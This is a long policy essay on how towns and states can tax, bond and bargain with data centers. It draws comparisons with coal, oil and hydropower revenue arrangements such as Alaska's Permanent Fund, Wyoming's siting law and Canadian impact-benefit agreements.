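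Residents also risk paying for water equipment that a data center needs. In The Dalles, Google agreed in 2021 to spend $28.5 million on the city's water system and to hand over groundwater rights, so it covered at least some of the cost of its own growth. Closed-loop cooling systems, which recirculate water, need far less water but usually more electricity, which moves part of the burden from the town to the grid.

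Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023 and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion. The second estimate depends heavily on how much reservoir evaporation an analyst attributes to hydropower. Little of the water used to generate electricity comes from the town where the data center stands, so the on-site figure is more relevant to a resident worried about the local aquifer.

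### Large-load tariffs

A *large-load tariff* is a set of terms for very big electricity users. Before the utility builds anything, the customer shows that it can pay, or posts collateral such as cash or a bank guarantee. This matters when the customer is a shell company with few assets. The customer then signs a contract for a fixed number of years and pays a monthly minimum based on the power it reserved, even if it uses less. If it leaves early, it owes an exit fee.

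Ohio's regulators approved a data center tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centers of more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they said they would need, for up to 12 years, including four years of building up to full use. A data center that reserved 500 megawatts and used 300 would pay for 425. AEP Ohio also requires proof of finances and charges an exit fee.

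Twelve years is still short for equipment that lasts decades. In the $120 million substation example, $72 million would be unpaid when the contract ended. The data center might well stay, but the minimum payment would not oblige it to.

The tariff also does not address the price of capacity. AEP Ohio runs the wires, but its customers' power comes from PJM's market, so a data center that pays for all the grid equipment it needs can still raise its neighbors' bills. Joseph Bowring, the head of Monitoring Analytics, wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. For those that can't, PJM would run a separate auction with 15-year contracts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from the cost of powering their data centers. Bowring says PJM's current rules make that impossible, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove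 $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

Responsibility for transmission costs is also unsettled. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that, according to advocates from five states, a federal order on large users in PJM left open who pays for network upgrades.

Oregon and Minnesota went further in 2025 by telling regulators to treat the largest users as a separate class of customer. Regulators divide a utility's costs among classes according to the costs each class causes. If data centers share a class with sawmills and food plants, those businesses pay some of the cost of data center growth. Oregon's law covers users of more than 20 megawatts and requires contracts of at least ten years. In both states utilities own many of their power plants, so regulators can charge a separate class for generation as well as wires. Oregon's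 law applies only to investor-owned utilities, so it does not cover the public utility district that serves The Dalles.

The clearest result so far is that developers request less power when requests cost them money. AEP Ohio had about 30,000 megawatts of data center requests before its tariff and about 13,000 afterward. Many of the projects that dropped out were probably speculative, from developers who asked several utilities for power but planned to build in one place. Removing them makes forecasts more accurate, which is worth money in a market that buys capacity based on forecasts. It is unknown whether household bills are lower as a result, since the tariffs are new and sites under construction have yet to use much power.

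### One county is paid and a region pays

The damage from a coal mine, such as polluted streams and broken roads, fell mostly on the county where the miners earned their wages, while distant cities bought the power. Data centers, by contrast, spread costs beyond the host county through electricity bills. Loudoun County's $1.3 billion in data center tax is roughly $3,000 for each of its approximately 440,000 residents. The $6.3 billion that the monitor attributes to data centers in the latest auction is about $94 for each person in PJM's territory, though businesses will pay much of it. Loudoun's residents also pay a share, but the tax revenue leaves them far ahead, while a household in New Jersey pays without getting any of the tax or a vote on Loudoun's zoning.

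County officials weighing a project therefore have little reason to consider its effect on bills. The mismatch may grow, because Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that planned data centers are going into census tracts with about one-fifth the population density of tracts without data centers. They also found that moving data centers would do little to reduce the pollution from generating their power, since 97 percent of the projected increase comes from the amount of electricity they use. That pollution affects people near power plants, who may live outside both the host county and the utility's territory.

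West Virginia's 2025 law comes closer to matching the people who share the tax revenue with the people who pay for power, because it spreads part of the property tax across the state. However, PJM's prices also affect customers in other states, who don't share in that revenue.

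## Severance taxes, permanent funds and their data center counterparts

West Virginia's 2025 law distributes data center tax revenue but creates no lasting savings. The state handled its coal taxes the same way. Other resource regions put part of the money into funds meant to outlast the mines and wells. Most of those funds survive, though nearly all have been raided, made a bad investment or faced a long dispute over who may spend the income.

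### Western severance taxes

Although coal and oil deposits can't move, a state can tax them heavily only if buyers have no cheaper source. Montana set its coal severance tax as high as 30 percent of the price in 1975, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1981. But buyers could turn to neighboring Wyoming, where taxes were lower and coal was cheaper to mine, and Montana's legislators halved the top rate by 1991.

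States also differ in how they use the money. Half of Montana's coal tax goes into a trust fund, which Governing describes as an example for other states. Colorado introduced its severance tax in 1977 and spends almost all of the revenue each year on water projects, natural resource programs and local communities. Dick Lamm, the governor at the time, still called the lack of a fund "outrageous" decades later, according to OK Energy Today's *Colorado mulls a special fund from oil and gas taxes* (2019).

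Wyoming voters approved a mineral trust fund in 1974. It receives about 40 percent of the state's severance tax, and its investment income goes into the general budget for legislators to spend, according to WyoFile's *Wyoming's Permanent Mineral Trust Fund can't entirely protect the budget*. Wirtz (2013), in *Saving for a rainy, oil-free day*, put the fund at more than $6 billion. The fund did not prevent a crisis when energy prices fell. In June 2016 severance tax collections were 34 percent lower than a year earlier, and the state was relying mostly on its savings and the trust fund, according to the Buckeye Institute's *Review of Wyoming's Fiscal Health*.

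North Dakota's Legacy Fund, which voters approved in 2010, receives 30 percent of the state's oil and gas taxes and had passed $10 billion by 2024. Spending the principal requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature, but legislators control the earnings, and their purpose was never set in law. In 2025 legislators committed part of the earnings to property tax credits for homeowners, which will be hard to withdraw if the fund earns poor returns for a decade.

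Pew Charitable Trusts (2016) found that only seven states had funds built from severance taxes, and that only Alaska and West Virginia had written a well-defined purpose into law. West Virginia's fund had better rules than North Dakota's, but the state created it about a century too late. After more than a century of coal mining, West Virginia was still not among the six states in the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's 2013 table, *States with Permanent Mineral Trust Funds*. Legislators created a Future Fund the next year but allowed deposits only under strict budget conditions. Coal revenue then collapsed, and the fund stayed empty for years.

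### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and lease income into a permanent fund. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save for later generations and to stop legislators from wasting the coming oil money. The legislature can spend the fund's income but can't spend the principal unless voters amend the constitution again. The rule leaves out severance taxes, and Wirtz notes that Alaska saved none of that money.

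Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the income. The formula in state law is

dividend = 21% × the fund's net income over five years × 50% / number of eligible residents

Alaska's legislators have to approve the Permanent Fund dividend every year, which left it open to a veto. In 2016 they appropriated about $1.36 billion under the formula, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, cutting the dividend to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* because the 1976 amendment protects only the money going into the fund.

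The legislature now sets the dividend. In 2026 the state paid nearly 600,000 people $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Excluding the energy payment, the dividend cost about $600 million, or 15 percent of the $4 billion the state is drawing from the fund this fiscal year. Most of the rest pays for public services. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), which manages the money, says the state now relies on the fund for most of its unrestricted revenue. Alaska therefore depends much less on oil and more on financial markets, which are less volatile but can still have bad years.

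The fund held $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). But legislators had not approved the yearly transfer, which would have added about $1.5 billion to the principal to offset inflation. The money remains in the fund's earnings account, where a later legislature can spend it. No one has spent the principal, but without the transfer, inflation reduces its real value.

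Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found that the Permanent Fund dividend had no effect on total employment, although critics of cash payments often worry that people will stop working. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that spending from the dividend created jobs in local services, which offset any tendency to work less.

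### Minnesota, Shetland and Norway

Alaska's fund belongs to the whole state. Three smaller arrangements, in which the money goes to the area around a mine, port or dam, are closer comparisons for a county that hosts a data center.

Companies on Minnesota's Iron Range mine taconite, a low-grade iron ore that they turn into pellets. Instead of ordinary property tax on their mines, they pay a production tax of roughly $3 a ton, which raises about $100 million a year. Part of the money goes to local governments and schools across the Range, including in towns without a mine. Another part goes to a state development agency, whose commissioner answers to the governor and works with a board of legislators mostly from the region.

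The state applies the tax to a plant's average output over three years. If a plant producing six million tons a year closes, its tax falls from $18 million to $12 million, then $6 million, then zero, so towns have some time to adjust. The agency's record as an investor is mixed. In the late 1980s it backed a factory in Hibbing that made chopsticks for Japan and closed within a few years.

Shetland, a group of islands north of Scotland, bargained with oil companies before the oil arrived. A 1974 act of Parliament gave the local council power to acquire land and run the harbor at Sullom Voe, where the companies wanted a terminal. They agreed to pay for the disturbance, and the council put the money, about £80 million by 2000, into a charitable trust. The trust spent money on care for older people, leisure centers and the arts for decades, and still held more than £200 million in the early 2010s.

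For most of that time nearly all the trustees were councilors, so the same people decided what the council would pay for and what the trust would. Scotland's charity regulator pressed for a change, and independent trustees became the majority. The council had also been covering running costs from its own reserves of oil money, and had to make deep cuts around 2012 to stop draining them.

Norway's law gives towns that host hydropower several kinds of income. Owners of the larger plants must offer up to 10 percent of their power to the host municipalities at roughly what it costs to produce, and the municipalities can resell what they don't need. The owners also pay license fees and a tax of 1.3 øre per kilowatt-hour, about an eighth of an American cent. Most of the tax goes to the municipality. The company subtracts the tax from what it owes the national government, so a town can collect it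 without becoming a more expensive place to build.

Municipal councils control most of this income, and some took large risks with it. In 2007 a group of Norwegian municipalities lost heavily on complex American securities that they had bought by borrowing against their future hydropower revenue. The law guaranteeing that revenue did not prevent such borrowing.

### What saving can buy

Suppose a county saves $20 million of data center tax every year for 20 years and earns 4 percent a year after inflation. The fund grows to

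$20 million × (1.04²⁰ − 1) / 0.04 ≈ $596 million

Of the roughly $600 million in the fund, $400 million is deposits and the rest is investment returns. The county can then spend 4 percent of the fund, about $24 million a year, for as long as the returns hold up. That is slightly more than the county was setting aside each year, and the income no longer depends on the data center.

The result depends heavily on the return. At 3 percent, the fund reaches $537 million and supports only $16 million a year. Many states restrict local governments to safe investments such as government bonds, which have often earned less than that. A small county would therefore probably do better in a fund that the state manages for several counties.

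Inflation also makes overspending tempting. If prices rise 2.5 percent a year, the fund will appear to earn about 6.6 percent, or $39 million. Spending all of it each year would stop the fund from growing, and after 20 years that $39 million would buy only what $24 million buys today. Alaska made the same mistake on a much larger scale when it skipped its transfer.

### Why save when nothing runs out

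Hartwick's rule covers resources that run out, and computing doesn't use up its site. A county still has reason to save a data center's taxes, because the owner may not replace the computers. If the county could count on those taxes forever, it would have no more reason to save them than to save the taxes on its supermarkets.

This suggests saving more of the revenue that could most easily disappear. Revenue from taxes on buildings is fairly steady and can reasonably pay salaries. Revenue from taxes on servers shrinks quickly, so it is safer to save it or spend it on one-time projects. Loudoun therefore needs a fund much more than Berkeley County, West Virginia, where nearly all the expected revenue would come from buildings.

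Loudoun's existing reserve could cover an error in its revenue forecast but not the departure of its data centers. If the county saved 10 percent of the $1.3 billion that data centers now pay each year, for 20 years at the same 4 percent return, it would have about $3.9 billion. That would support $155 million a year in spending, roughly an eighth of what data centers pay now.

State law can also make savings more valuable. According to Resources for the Future's *Save It or Spend It?*, property tax rates in Texas oil and gas counties fall by default during a boom but need voters' approval to rise again in a bust. A Texas county whose data center closes could face the same obstacle.

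The best argument against a fund is that poor counties have better uses for the money. A county with leaking schools may gain more from repairing them than from saving the money at a 4 percent return, and the repairs would count as investment under Hartwick's rule. But a new school also needs teachers, and the county may not be able to pay them if the data center has gone. A sensible compromise is to spend the early money on repairs and begin saving before the data center's first computers wear out.

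### What to charge for

A mine's output can be measured in tons and a well's in barrels, but a data center has no obvious unit of output. Four possible bases for a charge behave quite differently.

| Charge on | Ease of measurement | As the computers age | If the site goes idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | Easy with a utility meter, harder if the site makes its own power | Roughly steady | Falls at once |
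| Value of equipment | Requires the owner's purchase records | Falls quickly | Keeps falling |
| Computing capacity | Difficult, with no standard unit | Steady, then jumps when the owner upgrades | Steady until the owner removes the computers |
| Floor area | Easy | Steady | Steady |

A charge on electricity comes closest to a severance tax because it rises and falls with activity. It could also use Minnesota's three-year average, so that revenue would fall in steps after a shutdown. A charge on computing capacity would need repeated rate cuts, even though it sounds most like taxing the real product. New chips do far more work than the ones they replace, so a fixed rate would bring a steep tax increase every few years.

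Communities could also take a share of the company's earnings. Polimetrics, in *What Do Communities Actually Get From a Data Center?*, argues for a share of revenue rather than profit, because a company can shrink the reported profit of a single site through internal loans and pricing. A revenue share works for a colocation site, but a hyperscale site may have no revenue of its own.

Whatever the tax base, the rate can't go very high if companies can build their next project in another state. Companies that already have buildings will mostly pay, but a tax set with them in mind also affects where others build. A state tax stops counties from undercutting one another, though states can still compete. Kansas and Missouri agreed in 2019 to stop using tax breaks to lure employers across their border in the Kansas City area, which shows that neighboring states can agree to stop competing when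 both see what it costs them. Data centers would need a wider agreement because companies compare sites across much of the country.

Norway's approach avoids part of this problem. If a state let companies subtract a local data center charge from their state taxes, host counties would gain revenue without raising the companies' total tax bill. The state would lose the same amount, so legislators from other counties would have reason to object. This also works only if companies owe enough state tax to offset the charge.

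### Proposals, laws and first results

Two state bills have proposed charges on electricity production or use. In February 2026 a California senator introduced S.B. 1168, which would add surcharges on large data centers to help cover the cost of their electricity demand, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California to Consider Taxing Data Centers for Energy Rate Hikes* (2026). The Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 326* (2025) proposed a "State Energy Resource Severance Act" that would have taxed electricity production, extending the severance tax from coal to power. Neither bill is evidence of how much revenue such a charge would raise.

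Since July 2026, Virginia has taxed data centers' electricity use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, whether or not they claim the state's sales tax exemption. A site drawing a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and would owe about $9.6 million. The tax also covers electricity that data centers generate themselves, so operators can't avoid it by producing their own power.

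Virginia's electricity consumption tax can collect at most $600 million a year, and the state refunds anything above that, according to the National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Data centers would reach the limit at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. After that, new sites would lower everyone's effective rate without raising more revenue from the tax. The tax expires in June 2028 unless legislators renew it. Its $600 million limit is well below the cost of the state's sales tax exemption, which a state senator quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* estimates at $1.9 billion a year.

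The first collection brought in $25 million, Kutner reported in October (*Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*, 2026). If that covered all the power used in July and August, the tax would raise only $150 million a year. But the $25 million may not cover all of it, since operators that generate their own power pay quarterly and the first returns may be incomplete. Officials told Kutner they were optimistic about reaching $600 million.

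Virginia is spending the money rather than saving it. Some of it helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people, and Yancey (2026) warns in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that this could give the state an incentive to have more data centers built. That incentive weakens once collections reach their limit. The expiration date is a bigger risk to people with the cheaper insurance, because the money could stop even if every data center stays.

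Other states have reduced tax breaks for data centers to raise revenue. Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity in 2025 but kept the one for computers, and Iowa limited exemptions for new data centers to 10 or 15 years, according to Mathilda Scott of the Rockefeller Institute. Iowa won't gain revenue from the limit until the mid-2030s at the earliest. Maine passed a law excluding data centers that open on or after August 1, 2026, from two business tax programs, according to ION Analytics' *DWM Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026).

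In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine paused consideration of new sales tax exemptions while legislators studied the industry. Brown (2026), in *The daunting economic decision on data centers*, reports that the exemptions cost the state nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, almost 12 times the original projection. The pause doesn't cancel the exemptions that companies already have.

### New Albany's minimum payment

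New Albany, an Ohio suburb of about 11,000 people, has the longest record with a formula designed for data centers. The city has about 40 data centers and gets about 80 percent of its general fund from a 2 percent tax on wages earned there. Data centers employ few people for their size, so they would normally bring in very little wage tax. The city therefore estimates what an office or factory of similar size would have paid in wage tax and requires at least that much from any data center that receives a property tax exemption.

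The City of New Albany's *Sample Data Center CRA Agreement* (2026) exempts each building from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company guarantees a minimum yearly revenue, which rises by $1.11 for every square foot it builds beyond an initial size. Wage taxes, payments tied to rising property values and special community charges count toward the minimum, and the company pays any shortfall in cash. The guarantee continues for five years after the final exemption ends. The city can enforce it with a lien on the property, as it could for unpaid taxes.

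At $1.11 a square foot, a company with a 250,000-square-foot data center would guarantee about $277,500 a year, equal to the wage tax on a $13.9 million payroll. If the data center had 50 workers earning $100,000 each, the tax on their wages would cover $100,000, and the company would have to cover the remaining $177,500 from other sources.

Actual payments have exceeded the minimum. The community charges alone raised about $10 million for tax year 2024, nearly a fifth of the city's general fund revenue, Brown reports. One hyperscale company brought in roughly $3.6 million, as much as a $178 million payroll would have, according to the City of New Albany's *City Finances*. The land under the buildings also remains taxable, and one company's purchase of several hundred acres helped a school district go three years without asking voters for a new tax.

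New Albany spends the money on roads, parks and a larger police station instead of building a permanent fund. This turns some of the revenue into lasting public assets, but those assets would not replace the payments if the companies left after their guarantees expired.

Other towns can copy New Albany's principle more easily than its result. New Albany is rich, had strong power lines early, and has a business park with 26,000 workers, so it could have attracted other employers to the land. A remote county with no other bidder would get a much lower minimum by asking what an office would have paid. It may also lack the power to tax wages, in which case it would have to use the property tax from a warehouse or factory as its benchmark.

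The formula also measures what the town gives up by hosting a data center, which can be far less than the site is worth to the company. Data Center Frontier's *AWS Readies $3.5B for 5 More Ohio Data Centers* describes an Amazon project in New Albany with a minimum payment of $352,750 a year, rising to $1.1 million by 2031. The buildings are fully exempt from property tax for 15 years and 75 percent exempt for another 15. Loudoun would collect more than 20 times that $1.1 million from $1 billion of new servers in the first year.

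## Siting laws, benefit agreements and clean-up bonds

New Albany can enforce its minimum payment because a company must sign an agreement to pay it before getting the tax exemption. Mining regions also learned to bargain early, over other matters such as crowded roads, local hiring and abandoned pits, and many of their methods date from the 1970s.

### Wyoming's siting law

Wyoming passed its Industrial Development Information and Siting Act in 1975, when sociologists were studying boom towns such as Gillette. *Topic Summary* (Fuller, 2022), a memorandum by a lawyer for the state legislature, describes the procedure. Anyone planning a project above a certain cost, about $231 million in 2022, must apply to a council of seven residents. The applicant estimates how many workers will come from outside the area and how the project will affect the local economy and public services, and proposes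 ways to limit the harm. The council holds a hearing near the site within 90 days and rules within another 45.

The council must approve a project if it obeys the law, poses no serious threat to the area or its residents, and has an owner who can afford to dismantle it. Local governments can't add conditions afterward, so the hearing is their main chance to give their views.

The law requires developers to forecast the local impact but not to pay for it. Counties and towns present evidence of what they will have to spend on ambulances, police, roads and utilities. The council then sets a sum, which the state pays out of sales and use taxes during construction. The maximum is 2.25 percent of the cost of materials for projects up to $350 million (2.76 percent in special cases), 2 percent for larger projects below $850 million, and 1.5 percent for projects of $850 million or more. As a result,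 local governments can receive up to $17 million for a project with $849 million of materials, but only $12.75 million for one with $850 million.

Most of the evidence on how well the aid works comes from people with a stake in it. Legislators have complained that they couldn't tell how towns spent the money. One wondered whether towns were buying popcorn machines, according to WyoFile's *Lawmakers move to limit state aid to communities stressed by large construction*. In 2022 the legislature lowered the limits on aid for larger projects and required yearly reports. The Boswell Springs wind farm had brought its area $12.4 million under the old limit, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2021). The new limit would have allowed about $9 million.

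Local officials complain that the money comes too late. *Wyoming towns want energy developers to pay up front* (Bleizeffer, 2026) describes the small city of Mills, which expected about 1,000 workers for a solar farm. Mills and Natrona County spent hundreds of thousands of dollars getting ready, including $268,000 on an ambulance. Construction was due to start in 2024, but the project changed hands, and the new developer has delayed it another three years and cut its size by almost half. The mayor told legislators that Mills might not be repaid until March 2029, if at all.

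A county commissioner wanted developers to post a bond soon after getting a permit, so that they, not the town, would pay for a delay. Legislators asked their staff to draft such a bill. But the version in the Wyoming Legislature's *Industrial siting-upfront impact assistance payments* (2026) lets towns collect up to half of their aid early, still from state revenue, and requires nothing from the developer. It has no rule for recovering the money if nobody builds the project. If it passes, a delay like the one in Mills will cost the state instead of the city.

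Wyoming's main law for boom towns also exempts oil and gas drilling, so it did not cover the gas boom that strained Sublette County after 2000.

### Montana's coal board

Montana created its Coal Board and its coal severance tax in the same 1975 bill. The board gives grants to towns, counties, schools and tribes affected by coal. It awarded more than $73 million for 275 projects in its first 26 years, or about $265,000 each, according to the Montana Legislative Services Division's *Overview*. Unlike Wyoming's aid, this money comes from a tax on the industry that caused the costs, but it arrives only after mining has begun.

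Montana law requires the state's Coal Board to consider harm from a decrease in coal as well as an increase, according to the Montana Code Annotated's *Basis for awarding grants* (2026). But the board's income falls along with coal production. KTVH's *As Montana Coal Board doles out grants, questions loom* (2019) reports that members feared this at a meeting held as the two oldest units of the Colstrip power plant prepared to close. At that meeting they also approved money for a high school gym floor, water lines and a thrift store. Legislators have also "diverted money session after session", Bob Gilbert, a former legislator who represented coal counties, told Montana Public Radio (2015). A fund built on data center taxes would be vulnerable to both falling income and diversion by legislators unless it saved some of its income.

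### How data centers avoid Wyoming's review

Large data centers cost far more than Wyoming's threshold, so they should need the council's permit. However, the law exempts factories and similar plants in existing industrial parks, which counties can designate. Wulf (2025), in *Data Center Policy in Wyoming*, written for a conservation group, notes that a data center using this exemption also avoids formal impact aid. The exemption saves the developer time because state review can take up to 18 months.

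Converse County approved an industrial park of more than 140 acres in April 2026. The agenda didn't mention data centers, though a developer called Prometheus Hyperscale had been contacting the county about once a week. McFarland (2026), in *After Attorney General Says Don't, Converse County Won’t Fast-Track Data Centers*, reports that commissioners reversed the decision after four weeks of protest. The attorney general's office had advised that a county without zoning lacked the power to create the park.

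Prometheus moved its plan to neighboring Natrona County, which does have zoning. The company estimates that the project would bring 3,000 construction jobs, 150 permanent jobs and $80 million to $115 million a year in property tax, according to WyoFile. The reported cost of $500 million can't be the full investment, since that much tax would imply many billions. The company's founder, Trenton Thornock, called local control "much better than state siting oversight" and pointed out that the state's siting division has three employees. *Natrona County and Prometheus Hyperscale consider bypassing state review* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that the county was still considering the exemption from state review in October.

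If the county agrees, it could give up to $75 million in aid on $5 billion of materials. But the state would be paying that aid for an industry whose equipment it largely exempts from sales tax, so legislators have little financial reason to close the gap.

Other states rely on impact fees, one-time charges that developers pay toward roads, water systems or fire stations. Nord (2021), in *Development Impact Mitigation*, found that at least 30 states allow them. A fee must usually match the new development's share of the cost. Illinois allows fees only for roads, while Montana and Arizona also allow them for water, sewers and public safety. Unlike Wyoming's system, these fees make the developer pay, but they cover construction and not the salaries of extra police officers. Nord found no other state that used its own money to ease the effects of industrial projects, but seems to have overlooked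 Montana's coal board.

Natrona County also has to decide when to negotiate a benefit agreement. Thornock prefers to wait until the permits are final, because people in another county accused the company of bribery when it negotiated an agreement while seeking permits. Commissioner Peter Nicolaysen replied that the county would lose leverage by waiting. Both concerns are reasonable. Wyoming's siting council avoids the problem, because a public body sets the sum at a hearing and the developer gains nothing by being generous.

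### Agreements between mines and Indigenous communities

Mining companies in Canada have signed impact and benefit agreements with Indigenous communities for decades. A typical agreement sets hiring and training targets, reserves some contracts for local firms, arranges environmental monitoring and promises payments. In return, communities usually promise not to oppose the mine. The owner of the Raglan nickel mine in northern Quebec agreed in 1995 to share 4.5 percent of the mine's operating cash flow with nearby Inuit once it had recovered its initial investment.

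Indigenous communities' bargaining power over mines comes mainly from land rights and from governments willing to delay a permit. In 1996 the federal minister responsible for the Northwest Territories gave the company behind the Ekati diamond mine 60 days to make satisfactory progress in its talks with Indigenous groups before he would approve the project. At Voisey's Bay in Labrador, Innu and Inuit protests and a court order stopped early road building in 1997, and the communities approved their agreements five years later. An American county's nearest equivalent is its power over zoning.

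Many of these contracts are confidential, so a community can't easily learn what its neighbors got. Ken Caine and Naomi Krogman argued in 2010 that secrecy and promises not to object could leave communities with less power than the word "agreement" suggests. A Canadian law passed in 2014 requires mining companies to publish payments of C$100,000 or more to governments, including Indigenous governments since 2017, but the other terms can stay private.

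Enforcement is weaker still, because hiring clauses often require only reasonable efforts. In 2013, residents of Attawapiskat in northern Ontario blocked the winter road to De Beers' Victor diamond mine over jobs, housing and compensation, although their community had signed an agreement in 2005. The Ekati mine has a better arrangement, in which the company helps fund an independent agency that monitors its environmental record and reports publicly.

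### Data center agreements, term by term

Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) recommends contracts that are binding, public and free of confidentiality clauses. It also calls for companies to pay exit fees if they leave early and to publish their water use, jobs and taxes. Part of its argument is that agreements would help the industry keep building. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors.

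The paper also describes several existing deals. The table shows how a city could check each term and what pressure the company would face to comply.

| Deal | Term | How to check it | Pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania, with Chirisa | At most 20,000 gallons of water a day | Water meter | A claim under the contract |
| Lancaster | Use of clean energy | Depends on the definition | A claim under the contract |
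| Lancaster | Strict noise levels | Sound meter | A claim under the contract |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with Google and QTS | At least 31 full-time jobs at $26.20 an hour or more | Payroll records | Loss of a 70 percent tax exemption |
| Cedar Rapids | $400,000 a year for 15 years from Google | City accounts | A claim under the contract |
| El Paso, Texas, with Meta | About 100 permanent jobs | Payroll records | Little, since Meta described this as a plan |

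Lancaster's water limit is the clearest promise, because the city can check it with a meter. The clean energy term is harder to judge. Kassir (2026) explains in *A Question of Fit*, a Caltech policy paper, that a company can buy certificates for renewable power produced elsewhere, or at another time of day, and still draw mostly fossil-fuel power. A useful clause would state where and when the clean power must be produced.

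The Cedar Rapids job requirement is easier to enforce because the company loses a tax break if it doesn't meet it, so the city doesn't have to sue. But the requirement is low. Thirty-one full-time workers at the deal's minimum wage would together earn about $1.7 million a year, and a single data center can employ that many.

The El Paso deal shows why wording matters. Meta gets 80 percent off its property taxes for 35 years. In return, it estimated that it would initially use an average of 750,000 gallons of water a day and promised a yearly sustainability report. Residents will learn from the report how much water the data center used, but the report won't limit that use.

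Several of these deals are really tax-break contracts between a city and a company. An earlier model is the 2001 agreement that a coalition of neighborhood groups negotiated with the developer of a Los Angeles sports and entertainment district. The groups signed it themselves and could sue to enforce it. If only the city signs, residents depend on later councils to enforce the contract, and those councils may not want to upset their largest taxpayer.

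Penalties need to be large enough to deter companies from breaking their promises. Brookings cites a proposal for fines of up to $50,000 a day for willful violations. At that maximum, a company in violation every day for a year would owe about $18 million. That is a lot of money for a small developer, but a company with a $10 billion campus could decide to pay it.

### Gifts and pledges

Companies also offer money with few contractual terms. Hoplamazian (2026) reports in *Want an Animal Shelter?* that OpenAI, Oracle and others gave $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan, near a $43 billion data center. That is about 0.02 percent of the project's cost. Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. Maryland's energy office has told counties to write "wish lists" for developers.

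NorthPoint Development went further in Hazle Township, in Pennsylvania's old anthracite region, and proposed $10,000 for every household if it could build a data center for Amazon. Some residents called it a bribe. The township has perhaps 4,000 households, so the offer would total about $40 million. Cash has an advantage over a recreation center because residents can spend it on what they need. But only households in the township would receive it, though neighbors outside would also face the traffic and noise. It would also be paid only once, while the data center may operate for decades.

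Company pledges are broader. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers wouldn't raise other customers' bills, to replenish more water than it uses, to train and hire local people, and not to ask local governments for property tax breaks. The tax promise doesn't cover state sales tax exemptions, and Microsoft can change its policy whenever it likes. A county can find out how firm the pledge is by asking the company to put it in a contract with penalties.

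### Why coal's clean-up bonds fell short

Before 1977, many coal companies left without repairing the land they had mined. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of that year required coal companies to post a bond before they could get a permit. The bond has to be large enough for regulators to finish the repairs if the company fails. Regulators release it in stages and hold the last part until plants have grown back for at least five years, or ten in dry regions.

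The law allowed an exception called self-bonding, in which a financially strong company promises to pay. That promise loses its value when the company goes bankrupt, which is when regulators need it. Alpha Natural Resources had $411 million of self-bonds in Wyoming when it filed for bankruptcy in 2015, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million. Arch Coal and Peabody also filed for bankruptcy in 2016. Wyoming was lucky that its mines kept operating and that new or reorganized owners replaced the promises with outside guarantees.

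Some states used another exception and pooled the risk. West Virginia capped bonds at $5,000 an acre and covered any shortfall from a fund financed by a tax on coal. A pool can handle one failed company but not several at once, and coal companies tend to fail together. When the operator ERP collapsed in 2020, state officials told a court that taking over its 100-plus permits could bankrupt the fund. The environmental group Appalachian Voices estimated in 2021 that unfinished clean-up in seven eastern states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, against about $3.8 billion in bonds.

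A closed data center would be much cheaper to clean up than a mountaintop mine. Crews would mainly have to remove fuel tanks, batteries, generators and perhaps the building, and a site with a good power connection might attract a buyer. An on-site power plant would add to the cost, and Prometheus wants 300 acres for power generation alone.

Some counties have adapted their solar farm rules to data centers and require a plan for removing the equipment, backed by a bond or bank guarantee. Wyoming's siting law requires financial guarantees for wind and solar farms, but for other projects, including data centers, the siting council need only find that the owner can afford the clean-up, and a bond is optional. A gas-powered data center could therefore leave behind more equipment than a solar farm but have less money set aside for clean-up.

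Outside guarantees are affordable. If removal would cost $40 million and a bank charged 1.5 percent a year to guarantee it, the owner would pay $600,000 a year, a small expense for a campus worth billions. If a developer says it can't get such a guarantee, the county learns that banks have doubts. A guarantee from the parent company costs less but is the same as a self-bond. It is probably safe if the parent is Google, and much less safe if the parent is a developer that borrowed to build. The guarantee should start with construction, since a half-built site may have no tenant and little resale value.

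### Moratoriums and the Jay paper mill

A county can also temporarily block data centers with a moratorium, which gives officials time to write rules. This matters because many zoning codes allow data centers on industrial land without a special vote. Kassir warns that once a developer has applied under such a code, a town may have little power to refuse or add conditions.

A local pause can move the project elsewhere. Merzbach (2026), in *Executive order paves way for Wyoming data centers*, reports that Denver and several counties in Colorado and Idaho adopted moratoriums while Cheyenne, Wyoming, chose to go ahead. A statewide pause prevents counties from undercutting one another, but it also applies to counties that want the project.

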